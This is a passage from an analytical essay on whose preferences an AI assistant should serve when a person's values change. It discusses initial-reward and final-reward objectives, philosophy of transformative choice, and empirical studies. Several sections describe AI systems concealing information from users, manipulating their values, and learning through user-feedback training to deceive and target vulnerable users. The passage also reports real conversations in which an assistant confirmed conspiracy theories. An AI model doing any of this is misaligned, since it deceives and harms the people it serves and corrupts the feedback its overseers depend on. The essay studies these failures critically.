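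Lena would presumably object to this if she knew. Her reward function could include a penalty for hiding things from her, and a penalty of 5 points would save the dinner. Over a twenty-year horizon, though, the dinner lowers the expected reward by 8 points, so that penalty is too small. A designer could forbid concealment outright, but that would add a constraint on the assistant's methods to the rule about whose preferences count.

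The same calculation would make the assistant keep her away from a cult recruiter, which many people would welcome, but the objective does not distinguish the recruiter from the friend. Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, considers it a danger in itself to obstruct legitimate value change, meaning change that comes about in an acceptable way.

### The writer's curse

Lock-in at least keeps people as they are, but Carroll and colleagues also show that serving someone's initial preferences can require changing those preferences. They adapt their example, the writer's curse, from a passage in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*.

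Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will come to hate that life. The rule applies to two cognitive states, Derek's ambitious one now and his unhappy one as a poet.

1. The assistant records the ambitious Derek's reward function, which rates being a poet highly.
2. It looks for the policy that scores best on that function, and finds that it should encourage him to write.
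3. Derek becomes a poet, and doing so turns him into the unhappy Derek, who rates each further step of this life at −10.
4. The assistant goes on using the original function, by which everything is going splendidly, so it keeps encouraging him.

The assistant makes Derek hate poetry only because the outcome his first self wants most happens to involve that change. There is also no limit to how badly off he can end up. If the −10 were −1,000, the assistant would behave the same way, because its objective doesn't include that number.

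Another of the paper's examples shows the same pattern with an ordinary wish. A man drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two. He always falls one unit short of his target, so the assistant can get him to two only by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. He has then gone from −1 to a perfect 0 by his original standard, but he is at −5 by his new one, which includes the anxiety.

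A defender of the rule could reply that Derek got what he asked for. He wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and plenty of people admire artists who make that choice. The reply has some force when he starts, but it is much weaker in the fifth year, when he wants to stop and his assistant is still urging him on. It also depends on his having understood what he was choosing. He had never lived as a poet, so he may have understood it no better than Lena understands the posting.

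Following prior preferences is not always the cautious option. It can seem so in Lena's case because her present preferences happen to favour the life she already has. Suppose she has a friend who is desperate to go and rates life after the posting at 8 and staying at 5, but who would rate the life she got at 1 after the experience. Under the same rule, the assistant would help her go.

### Asking again

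The obvious fix is for the assistant to ask Lena about her values every year and plan by her latest answers. Carroll and colleagues work out what happens in their examples when the AI replans at every step, using the person's current reward function to judge the whole future it is planning for.

This helps Derek, because the assistant stops pressing him to write once he is unhappy. But it still makes him a poet in the first place, because his reward function at that point is the ambitious one. If giving up poetry revived his old ambition, the assistant would make him a poet again. The results are similar for a reader whose news feed can show him clickbait. He likes it at first, so the system shows it to him and switches to real news only after he has become disillusioned.

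Updating does not help Bob if he begins as a conspiracy theorist. Each time the AI asks, he says he wants more of the same, and the AI's own behaviour keeps him giving that answer. Carroll and colleagues conclude that periodic retraining need not undo lock-in, since a locked-in person may express the same preference again.

Lena's ratings show how reassuring this could look from outside. The assistant helps her stay because she prefers staying by 4 points. A year later it asks again, and she now prefers it by 5, since living the life she chose has raised her rating of it from 6 to 7. Every further survey would seem to confirm that the assistant had been right, even if it had hidden the dinner invitation. Retraining can detect changes that have happened, but not changes that the assistant prevented.

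### A simulation of shifting norms

So far the examples have involved one person and a handful of states. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, asked what would happen if a whole population had personal assistants that were anchored to their users' past values. The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, simulated 1,000 pairs of users and assistants, usually for 10,000 steps. They represented each user's values as a point $V$ in a space of 60 dimensions. A second point, $E$, stands for the values that best fit current social conditions, and it moves, either by slow drift or in sudden shocks. The assistant keeps a record $M$ of its user's values. At each step,

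$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha(M_t - V_t) + w(E_t - V_t) + \text{neighbours} + \text{noise},$$

$$M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)M_t + \lambda V_t.$$

The user learns from her surroundings at rate $w$, while her assistant pulls her values towards its record of them with strength $\alpha$. Her values also move towards her neighbours' average and change a little through random exploration. The record updates towards her current values at rate $\lambda$. The paper calls $\alpha$ "alignment strength", which is slightly misleading because $\alpha$ does not measure how accurate the record is.

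Users did worse the higher $\alpha$ was. For an environment that moves steadily in one direction at speed $v$, Tomašev and colleagues prove that a single user ends up trailing it by a distance of

$$\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w}\,v.$$

At the default settings of $\lambda = 0.1$ and $w = 0.05$, a user whose assistant exerts no pull is 20 steps behind. She is 40 steps behind with $\alpha = 0.1$ and 120 steps behind with $\alpha = 0.5$. Any fixed positive value of $\alpha$ increases the lag.

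She is also unlikely to notice. In the model, people use their assistants less when the record $M$ no longer resembles them. But the distance between a user and her record settles at $v/\lambda$, which doesn't depend on $\alpha$. A strong pull leaves the user and her record further behind the world but no further from each other, so she goes on trusting the assistant. The paper calls this a trust trap.

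Sudden shocks gave similar results. After a very large one, a population with $\alpha = 0.1$ fared badly but recovered quickly, while a population with $\alpha = 0.5$ remained badly adapted and kept using its assistants heavily. Tomašev and colleagues describe the second population as trapped, but the run stopped 120 steps after the shock. If the environment then stays constant, their equations imply that the record eventually catches up with the user and the pull disappears. Without neighbours and noise, the slowest part of the gap takes about 46 steps to shrink by 63% when $\alpha = 0.1$, and about 128 steps when $\alpha = 0.5$.

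It becomes permanent if the record never updates. Setting $\lambda$ to zero most closely matches the initial-reward objective, and the user then settles at a fixed point between her old values and the new conditions. She gets a third of the way to the new conditions with $\alpha = 0.1$ and one-eleventh of the way with $\alpha = 0.5$. Updating the record quickly therefore helps more here than it does for Bob, because users in the simulation are always learning from a world that their assistants don't control, so there is always some change to record.

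Tomašev and colleagues also tried letting $\alpha$ fall whenever a user was far from $E$. This freed her to adapt, but a record that updated slowly pulled her back once $\alpha$ rose again. Making the record update faster at the same time largely solved the problem. But a real assistant would need some substitute for $E$, since it cannot observe which values best fit current conditions.

The evidence that assistants exert this sort of pull is indirect. The paper cites a randomised experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. But they moved towards the model's opinions, whereas the simulation depends on people moving towards their own past opinions.

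The model also has a more basic limitation. It defines a user's success largely by how close she and her record are to $E$, so holding her back from $E$ is bound to count as a loss. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that society can also move in a harmful direction, for example by eroding human rights protections, and that an anchor to older values might then be protective. Lena's case has no agreed $E$, so her assistant would have to work out whether the posting would improve her values before it could tell whether holding on to the old ones was harming her.

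## Following the preferences predicted for afterwards

Lena's assistant could instead defer to the woman she is going to become. It would predict how she will see things afterwards and choose the path that this later Lena rates most highly. Carroll and colleagues call this the final-reward objective. If $\theta_H$ is her cognitive state at the end of the period the assistant plans for, the assistant picks the policy with the highest expected value of

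$$U_{\text{final}} = R_{\theta_H}(x_0) + R_{\theta_H}(x_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_H}(x_{H-1}).$$

This objective differs from the initial-reward objective only in its subscript. But the assistant's choices help determine $\theta_H$ and cannot alter $\theta_0$, so under this rule the assistant can influence the preferences used to judge it.

In the posting example, Lena would later rate her life at 8 a year if she went and 7 if she stayed. Over ten years that totals 80 against 70, so the assistant helps her go. Her present ratings, which favour staying by 6 to 2, and her present dread of the hardship don't enter the calculation. The posting itself counts only as she will see it in retrospect, so the assistant will help her go unless she would then subtract more than 10 points for it.

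The rule is appealing because people often understand an experience better once they have had it. Lena's rating of 2 for life after going is largely a guess, but she will know what she is rating once she comes back. The rule also avoids lock-in, since it doesn't hold Lena to values she no longer has.

But its result here depends on comparing an 8 from one Lena with a 7 from another. If both of the returned Lena's ratings were 3 lower, a change no reward model could detect, the totals would be 50 and 70, and the assistant would help her stay.

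The choice of end date matters too. Suppose Lena goes, spends nine years rating her life at 8, and becomes disillusioned in the tenth, when she looks back on all of it as worth 1 a year. Her total is then 10, and the nine years she enjoyed count for 9 instead of the 72 she would have given them at the time. Even with perfect forecasts, which no assistant has, the rule judges every year by the preferences Lena has on the last day and ignores the ones she had before.

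### Being glad afterwards

A more modest rule would avoid comparing the 8 with the 7. The assistant would only predict whether Lena will be glad of the choice, meaning that she will prefer what happened to the alternative. But she would be glad of either path, so the rule doesn't help the assistant choose between them.

Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, argues that a deeper problem would remain even if only one path passed. She starts with a case where the reasoning works. She is deciding one evening whether to work on a paper or see a film, realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should work. A fourteen-year-old could reason in the same way that she should have a baby now, because she will love the child and be glad she had it. Almost everyone thinks this reasoning is mistaken, but it is hard to say why.

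Some predicted gladness is worthless as a guide to choice. A drug might make someone delighted with terrible decisions, or an explorer might come home thrilled because misleading evidence convinced her she had made a discovery. Harman sets these cases aside. The young mother isn't deluded, and it is reasonable for her to be glad that her child exists.

Harman identifies the principle that would make the reasoning valid and calls it Reflection for Desires. It holds that a person should prefer something now if she reasonably expects that she will later prefer it, that the later preference will be reasonable, and that she will then be no worse placed to know the facts or judge what is valuable. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible because beliefs always aim at the truth, so a future self who is at least as well informed can serve as an expert.

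Harman argues that preferences have no such fixed target, because what a person can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom she loves. A woman who had a child at fourteen can admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer the life that contains her son. She doesn't have that reason before she conceives, because there is no son to love yet, and the choice is a bad one even though her later preference will be reasonable.

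Harman extends this to people's attachment to their own character. Someone may reasonably come to prefer having lived through a terrible ordeal that shaped them, although it would have been unreasonable to want it beforehand. In another example, much like Lena's, Harman imagines joining the Army Reserves in peacetime, which would make her tougher and more respectful of authority. She doesn't value those traits now but would come to value them. Her view implies that the prospect of coming to value them is no reason to enlist.

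The assistant can't settle the matter by choosing the path Lena would be *more* glad of, because her two later selves are equally glad. Even when one later self would be gladder, Harman has a counterexample to this rule. A mother of four is barely coping and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If she has the child, she will find the thought of its not existing unbearable, whereas if she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad that she was sensible. Love produces stronger preferences than prudence does, so this rule will tend to favour whatever creates attachments.

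Harman still thinks that predicted gladness is usually good evidence of what someone should do. In the example of the paper, the value of finishing the work explains both why she should do it and why she will be glad she did. Predicted gladness is not good evidence when something else explains it, such as love for a particular person or an inability to identify with the person she would otherwise have been.

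Harman attributes to Philip Pettit the objection that she has refuted the principle only for preferences that rest on love. She replies that once the general principle has failed, nothing supports a restricted version of it. In Lena's case, this reply seems to dismiss the restricted version too quickly. The returned Lena might rate her life at 8 because she is attached to her colleagues and to the person she has become. She might also have learned to recognise something worthwhile in the work that she cannot see now, and then her rating would be evidence about the choice. The assistant needs to know which explanation is right, but it cannot tell from the rating alone, which is 8 in both cases.

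### What to ask people who have done it

If the assistant cannot tell from the rating alone, it could look at the reasons for the rating. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, discusses Cecile, who cannot imagine being a parent and asks people she knows whether having children was worth it. Sebo and Paul point out that many parents come to prefer having had the particular child they had. Cecile's friends may therefore reason from "I wouldn't be without my daughter" to "my life is better than it would have been", which doesn't follow.

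Harman recommends that Cecile ask parents why they say they're glad they had children, instead of ignoring them. If a father is glad mainly because his daughter wouldn't otherwise exist, his answer gives Cecile little help in deciding whether to have a child. But she can learn from him if he has thought about what he gained, what he lost and how his life would probably have gone without children. A person can also be glad of a choice without thinking it was right. Harman imagines a mother who is glad she had her son as a teenager but thinks she shouldn't have done it.

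For Lena's assistant, this suggests asking returned relief workers "What did you gain and lose, and would you advise someone like your earlier self to go?" rather than "Are you glad you went?", because the first question partly separates evaluation from attachment. A satisfaction score out of ten would not separate them at all. A worker who says that she met her husband there has given a poor reason for Lena to go, but one who describes doing useful work and sleeping badly for two years gives her information she can use. People may still misjudge a life they never led, as Harman accepts.

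### A case in which researchers followed both branches

Usually nobody can observe what a person would have thought on the path she didn't take. The nearest substitute is to compare similar people who took different paths because of their circumstances. The Turnaway Study, led by Diana Greene Foster at the University of California, San Francisco, did this with nearly 1,000 women who sought abortions at 30 US facilities between 2008 and 2010. Some arrived shortly before the facility's gestational limit and had an abortion, while others arrived shortly after it and were turned away. Researchers interviewed the women about a week later and then every six months for five years.

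At each point over the five years, more than 95% of the women who had abortions said it had been the right decision for them. Of those turned away, 65% still wished a week later that they could have had the abortion. That figure fell to 12% after the birth, 7% by the child's first birthday and 4% after five years.

The second group's judgements changed more. Most of these women had wanted an abortion and did not get one, but within a year few of those who had given birth still wished they had had the abortion. The first group got the abortions they asked for, so their earlier and later judgements mostly agreed. The figures for the two groups resemble Lena's table, in that a large majority on each path did not wish they had taken the other.

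The comparison has limits. Fewer than four in ten of the eligible women agreed to take part, and many left before the end. The two groups also answered different questions. A woman can stop wishing she had had an abortion without thinking it was right to refuse her one, and a mother raising the child may find it hard to tell an interviewer that she still wishes she had ended the pregnancy. The study also found more financial hardship among the women who were turned away, which their answers about the abortion would not reveal.

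Neither set of answers can settle whether a particular woman should have an abortion, or what the law should be. Harman rejects the argument that a pregnant woman should continue the pregnancy because she would then be glad of her child. By the same reasoning, women's later satisfaction with an abortion doesn't show that someone else should have one. Both sides also have arguments that don't depend on these figures.

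### Choosing for someone else

Harman's examples mostly concern people choosing for themselves. An assistant that steers Lena into the posting is closer to a parent who makes a child take piano lessons and says "you'll be glad I did it". In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) asks when that prediction makes it permissible to treat someone in a certain way.

She begins with the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who described parental control as a bet that children will eventually see the wisdom of it. This view has some appeal because it makes parents attend to what their child will care about, and because they can use it when nobody agrees on what is best. But she counters with the story of a French circus clown whose father broke his legs when he was a boy so that he would walk comically. As an old man, the clown blessed his father for it. The father could have predicted his son's approval, but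 that obviously didn't entitle him to break the boy's legs.

John Rawls explained such cases by arguing that a treatment can't be justified by the approval it produces. He imagined a psychiatrist whose treatment would make a patient abandon her philosophical beliefs and then endorse the treatment. Howard thinks this argument rules out too much, because every value has some cause, and parents shape their children's values all the time. A woman who loves the piano because of lessons she once hated can give reasons for loving it that don't mention the lessons.

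Howard thinks the error is to consider only one possible future. A parent should ask what the child would think after each of the available choices, and whether each attitude would be reasonable. The lessons can be justified if the child would reasonably be glad of them and would reasonably regret not having had them. The clown's father should not break his son's legs, because although the son would be glad either way, there is reason to distrust the gladness that would follow the injury.

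Harman treats the expectation of being glad about a choice as a reason to make it, though special circumstances can defeat that reason. Howard thinks the expectation is no reason at all until someone has considered the alternatives, even when the person's values won't change. For example, a person choosing between working on a paper and seeing an old friend may well be glad of whichever she picks.

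The test gives no answer for Lena, because she would be glad to have gone but would not regret having stayed. Suppose instead that she would regret turning down the posting, so that after staying she would rate life after staying at 4 and life after going at 6. Then she would approve of going whether she went or stayed, and the test would support going. Harman has a reservation even about this case, because someone might reasonably regret a right choice if people can have reasonable aversions that work like reasonable attachments in reverse. She leaves open whether such aversions exist.

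Howard also warns that the chooser can still go wrong when someone will be glad either way. One option may be much worse, so the chooser has to look for other grounds for the choice. She doesn't think the father should ask which life would make his son *more* glad, because the father's own action shapes the values by which the son will judge. The final-reward objective makes this kind of comparison when it compares Lena's 8 with her 7.

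Finally, Howard focuses on parents partly to set aside the question of who has the authority to decide. Lena, however, is an adult who can refuse. Even if every possible later Lena approved of the posting, that would only give the assistant a good argument for it, and the assistant would still need her agreement.

### Approval that adapts to what is available

Howard distrusts the clown's gladness because it may be an adaptive preference, one that a person forms in response to the options open to her. In the usual example, a fox who cannot reach the grapes decides that they are sour. Howard follows the philosopher Jon Elster, who locates the problem in how the preference forms. As someone's options shrink, she unconsciously comes to prefer something she can still have, and her contentment becomes hard to distinguish from resignation. Breaking the boy's legs was meant to close off other careers,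 so his father should see that the boy might end up loving the circus because little else was left.

If Lena came home with an injury that ended her old career, her 8 might partly reflect her accommodation to that loss. Staying could have a similar effect. Her rating of the life she kept rises from 6 to 7 once the posting is no longer on offer, and some of that rise may be the fox's reasoning. An assistant that discounts one of these ratings because Lena adapted has to examine the other just as closely.

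Discounting people's approval in this way has its own danger, which is clearest in the debate about disability. Harman and Howard both discuss parents deciding whether a deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, a device that gives some deaf people access to sound. Harman assumes that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, but she thinks that deaf adults who are glad to be deaf are entirely reasonable, because deafness has shaped who they are. Howard rejects the assumption and argues that parents can reasonably refuse to see deafness as leaving a child with fewer options. Many of the obstacles deaf people face come from how society treats them.

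Both cite the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who criticised explaining away disabled people's satisfaction as adaptive preference. A theory that starts by assuming disability is bad for people can dismiss any disabled person who reports a good life, so no such report could count against it. Khader's *Adaptive preferences* raises a related worry about deprived people. If we define their adaptive preferences as failures of autonomy, we are especially likely to discount their own view of their lives, even though they may be making the best of bad conditions or have a different idea of a good life.

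Some philosophers doubt that adaptation is the problem. In *In defense of adaptive preferences*, Bruckner argues that many of these preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, and he uses the person's reflective endorsement to identify them. This test works for someone who gives up a hopeless ambition and finds another she cares about, but it is less helpful with the clown, who seems to endorse his life on reflection. *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* argues that if the standard examples are problematic, it cannot be because the preferences are adaptive. On this view, the assistant should ask directly what was wrong with the injury or with how Lena came to accept it.

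Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, seems to offer the most useful distinction for Lena's case. She argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in time and bad for her from another. After a transformative experience, satisfying her new preference may be better for the person she now is than satisfying her old ones. Before the experience, she may still have grounds to object to acquiring it. If Lena comes home injured and grows to love a quieter life, her assistant should help her live it, but it doesn't follow that the assistant had a reason to send her. The final-reward objective uses one set of preferences for both decisions, so it cannot capture this distinction.

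### The test for nudges

Governments and employers faced a version of this problem before AI assistants did. A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any option, for example by enrolling employees in a pension scheme unless they opt out. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". They meant this to stop officials from imposing their own tastes, but the phrase doesn't specify when people should make that judgment.

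*Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) quotes Sunstein's example of a woman whose employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She likes it and has no interest in switching. In a parallel world she starts with a different plan and is just as content. The example comes from Sunstein's debate with the economist Robert Sugden, which shows that if people come to prefer whatever they are steered towards, any nudge that changes a decision will pass the test.

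A health plan need not change who a person is, but some legal interventions lead to transformative experiences. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the "as judged by themselves" test is indeterminate in such cases, because people may be happy with whichever choice they make. They suggest that assessing welfare directly might break the tie, though they see serious questions about whether the two lives can be measured on one scale. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, responds to an earlier version of their criticism by proposing a replacement test that takes account of a person's different selves.

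The indeterminacy is worse for an assistant than for a pension scheme. An official usually picks one default for everybody and leaves it in place, while Lena's assistant can keep adjusting its advice to her until it finds something she will approve of afterwards.

### What the rule rewards in an AI

So far the assistant has had two paths to choose from, each of which determined Lena's later values. A capable assistant could also try to change those values itself. Suppose it could help her stay and then spend a year gently persuading her to expect less from life, until she rated the same job and flat at 9. Ten years at 9 would total 90, more than the 80 for going or the 70 for simply staying, so lowering her expectations would count as a success under this objective.

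Carroll and colleagues give a similar example. Alice, who has health problems, asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant aims at her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her, so it soothes her and supports her bad diet. Alice ends up sincerely satisfied, but when she made the request she would have been horrified by this outcome.

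The case of Bob and the conspiracy theories shows how strong the incentive can be. Bob at first rates being left alone at 10 and being shown the theories at −100. Once converted, he rates being shown them at +100. The table compares the final-reward objective with a real-time objective, which scores each step by the preferences Bob has when that step begins.

| Number of steps | Leave Bob alone | Convert him, real-time score | Convert him, final score |
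|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |

Under the real-time objective, Bob's first reaction, a reward of −100, delays the net gain from converting him. The final-reward objective doesn't count that −100, because the converted Bob evaluates every step, including the one that converted him. A single step is therefore enough for a net gain. Carroll and colleagues describe the final-reward objective as giving carte blanche for influence.

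The same calculation also leads the AI trainer to nudge the tired Diana into exercising, which many people would welcome. So the rule sometimes recommends influence that seems good, but it recommends Bob's conversion for the same reason.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF resembles the final-reward objective on a small scale, although nobody trains AI systems on ratings that people give ten years later. A rater judges an answer after reading it, when it may already have affected her by flattering her, sounding authoritative or leaving out something she would have wanted to know. If those effects raise her rating, training makes answers of that kind more likely. The parallel is loose, since a flattering paragraph seldom changes anyone's core values, and Carroll and colleagues also compare RLHF to an objective that looks only one step ahead. But it does explain why asking for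 a judgement at the end of an interaction doesn't stop the interaction from influencing that judgement.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) tested what happens when the ratings come from users instead of paid annotators. Language models were trained with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, in settings modelled on practical uses. The models reliably learned extreme ways of gaming the feedback, including manipulation and deception. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

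That makes the problem easy to miss. An auditor who checked conversations with 50 randomly chosen users would have about a 36% chance of finding no vulnerable users. The experiment shows that a model can learn to treat people differently according to how easily it can win their approval. It cannot show how often this happens in deployed products, because its users were simulated and the vulnerable ones were designed to be that way.

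*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real users. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that risked leading users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Claude models classified the conversations, and the researchers checked a sample of the labels against human ones. Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were much more frequent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

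In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe risks received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it sometimes preferred the riskier response. They suggest that these results may show a weakness of training on short-term approval, but acknowledge that people may simply like to defer.

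In one group of about 50 cases, users sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately, and some said, "It wasn't me." Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had taken actions they recognised as contrary to their values in 0.018% of the sampled conversations. They could detect this regret only when users returned to the same conversation to express it, so the true rate is probably higher. Among rated conversations, those with these signs had a lower share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline.

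Asking for the rating a week later would probably help with the messages, because the people who sent them still had the values and judgement to see that something had gone wrong. It would help much less with another group that Sharma and colleagues describe, users who had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that the AI had confirmed. Some had ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators, and most expressed continued belief and no regret. In the rated set, users still gave favourable ratings to conversations with signs that they had taken on distorted beliefs. Like the converted Bob, such users might well still give the AI a good rating a week later.

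## How well later preferences can be predicted

So far, Lena's assistant has had the exact ratings that her later selves would give their lives. A real assistant would have to forecast those ratings, and it could easily confuse three different predictions. It might predict that if Lena takes the posting, she will feel tired and lonely most evenings, value the relief work more than her old career, and endorse her decision to go. Any one of these predictions could be true while the other two are false.

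The rules require different predictions. The initial-reward objective scores every outcome by what Lena values now, so it requires predicting her later feelings only to the extent that she already cares about them. The final-reward objective requires predicting what she will value on each path, in enough detail to rate both lives on a common scale. A rule that depends only on whether she will be glad of her choice requires predicting just that, and Howard's test requires the same prediction for every option.

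### How people expect to feel

Psychologists call predicting one's own emotions affective forecasting. People are usually right about whether an event will feel good or bad, but they tend to overestimate how strongly it will affect them and for how long. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after a tenure decision. The professors expected to be much happier if they received tenure than if they were refused it. But former assistant professors who had been refused tenure reported being about as happy as those who had received it.

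People make the same error about serious hardship. For *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues had dialysis patients and healthy people record their moods at random moments over a week. The patients' moods were about as good as those of the healthy group, who had expected life on dialysis to be far more miserable than the patients reported.

Part of the error may come from how researchers word their questions. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) pointed out that researchers often ask people to predict how they will feel about a particular event, then compare the prediction with how they later feel in general. People overestimate how strongly they will feel by less, or not at all, when both questions are about the event.

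Daily life on the posting may therefore be less unpleasant than Lena expects, and her assistant could reasonably tell her so. But a dialysis patient can be in good spirits most days and still be willing to give up a great deal for working kidneys. Evidence that Lena would feel better than she expects doesn't show that she would come to value relief work or think she was right to go.

### How much people expect to change

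The best-known evidence on people's forecasts of their own values comes from *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013), which surveyed more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68. Some predicted how much they would change over the next ten years, and others reported how much they had changed over the last ten. The researchers then compared predictions with reports from people ten years older. For example, they compared how much 30-year-olds expected to change by 40 with how much 40-year-olds said they had changed since 30.

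At every age, people expected less change than the older group remembered. This held for personality, the importance they gave to ten basic values such as success and security, and preferences such as favourite music and hobby. The gap for values narrowed with age but remained among people over 50. In a final experiment, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform that week.

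The comparison depends on memory, and people might exaggerate how much they used to differ. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, argued that data on actual change would make the finding easier to believe. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to supply such data for personality, using a correlation that equals 1 when two sets of answers match perfectly and falls as they diverge. The correlation was 0.52 in a separate survey that tested the same people about ten years apart. In their own sample, it was 0.51 between current and remembered personality and 0.65 between current and predicted personality. So the remembered change was about the right size, and the predicted change was too small.

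This check is weaker than it looks because the separate survey used a different questionnaire. Also, when people take a short questionnaire twice, ten years apart, some of their answers differ by chance. This error affects predictions differently, because people describe their present and future selves in one sitting. For values, the researchers had no data on actual change to compare with the predictions.

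The writer David Berreby reports a second objection, from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Suppose someone thinks that each of five preferences has a 30% chance of changing. Her best guess about each is that it will stay the same, so she answers "same" five times. Yet she should expect one and a half changes on average, and there is an 83% chance of at least one. Someone who saw only her answers would wrongly conclude that she expected no change.

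The objection also seems to apply to the ratings of values. Someone who expects her values to shift, but doesn't know in which direction, may sensibly give her present ratings as her forecast. Quoidbach and colleagues partly answered this by asking another 1,163 people directly how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person", and the gap remained. This is reasonable evidence that people underestimate how much they will change overall, but it doesn't show how badly they forecast their values in particular.

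A more recent study, *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026), has much better data on actual change. The researchers asked 887 Americans how much the average person changes in 25 characteristics between the ages of 15 and 90, rather than how much they expected to change themselves. Participants rated the "Big Five" personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness) as more stable than nearly all the other characteristics, which included health, income and self-esteem.

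The researchers then estimated the real changes from eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands. Average extraversion was 0.78 standard deviations lower at 90 than at 15, while conscientiousness was 0.48 higher. Personality traits changed about as much as most other characteristics, and often more. Across the whole list, participants' ratings correlated at 0.59 with the measured net change between the two ages, but they ranked personality too low. Because the comparison was relative, it can't show how far people misjudge the change in any one trait.

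For Lena's assistant, average changes matter less than the individual changes behind them. If half of a population became much more religious and the other half much less, the average would stay the same. Wright and colleagues compared 32 characteristics on a common scale, and importance of religion, probably the closest thing to a core value in the surveys, showed the least total movement. That result is little guide to how much individuals changed. They also note that life events have small and inconsistent average effects on personality, although some people do change. An assistant relying on the average would predict that the posting will probably leave Lena much as she is, which the example supposes to be false.

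### Letting a coin decide

Surveys like these follow people through the lives they actually lead, so they can't show what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. To study that, the economist Steven Levitt used a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin (*Heads or Tails*, Levitt 2020). Usually heads meant making the change and tails meant keeping things as they were. People tossed the coin 22,511 times in about a year, over questions ranging from whether to dye their hair to whether to quit a job, end a relationship or have a child. Levitt surveyed them two months and six months later.

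Surprisingly, 63% of respondents had followed the coin toss at two months, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. For important decisions, the figure was 56%. Getting heads made someone about 11 percentage points more likely to make an important change.

Because the coin was random, Levitt could estimate the effect of the change itself:

$$\text{effect of changing} = \frac{\text{average happiness after heads} - \text{average happiness after tails}}{\text{share who changed after heads} - \text{share who changed after tails}}.$$

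The division is needed because most people would have done the same thing whichever way the coin landed. If an 11-percentage-point difference in behaviour produced a 0.1-point difference in average happiness, the people whom the coin swayed must have gained about 0.9 points on average. This assumes that the coin affected happiness only by changing what people did. If getting heads also made people happier in some other way, the estimate would be too high by about nine times that effect.

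In an earlier version of the paper, Levitt (2016) estimated that making an important change raised happiness at six months by about one standard deviation, a very large effect. At two months the estimate was positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The estimated gains at six months were large for both quitting a job and ending a relationship.

These results measure feelings. To measure endorsement, Levitt asked participants whether they had made the correct decision and whether they would make it again. Those whose coin toss came up "change" were more likely to say yes to both. But he asked these questions only at two months, so the experiment can't show whether anyone regretted the choice at six months.

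In the two-month answers, happiness was only weakly related to endorsement of the decision. Its correlation was 0.18 with thinking the decision correct and 0.10 with being willing to repeat it. These correlations are probably low partly because of noise, since the two endorsement questions had a correlation of only 0.28 with each other. Still, an assistant that used Lena's mood to estimate whether she endorsed her decision would often be wrong.

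Participants were also poor at predicting their own behaviour. Among those who said before the coin toss that they were certain to make the change, about 80% of those whose toss came up in favour of it had made it two months later, compared with fewer than half of the rest.

Levitt tentatively concludes that people are too cautious about major changes, which would count in favour of the posting. But his participants were mostly young, male and educated, had found him through his popular work, and were willing to use a coin toss to help them decide. Many never answered the follow-up surveys. To check for bias, he also surveyed friends and relatives whom some participants had named as witnesses. Their answers suggested that people who had followed the coin were more likely to reply, which exaggerated the coin's estimated influence on behaviour, but he found no clear sign that this distorted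 the estimated effect on happiness.

Six months is also a short time for a transformative experience. Most people whose coin came up heads for having a child would not yet have become parents. The experiment measured happiness and satisfaction but did not test whether anyone's values had changed.

### Finding people like Lena

Levitt's estimate applies to people so undecided that a coin could sway them. Lena prefers staying by 6 to 2, so she isn't one of them. This is an example of the reference-class problem. A person belongs to many groups with different track records, and a forecast depends on which group the forecaster uses.

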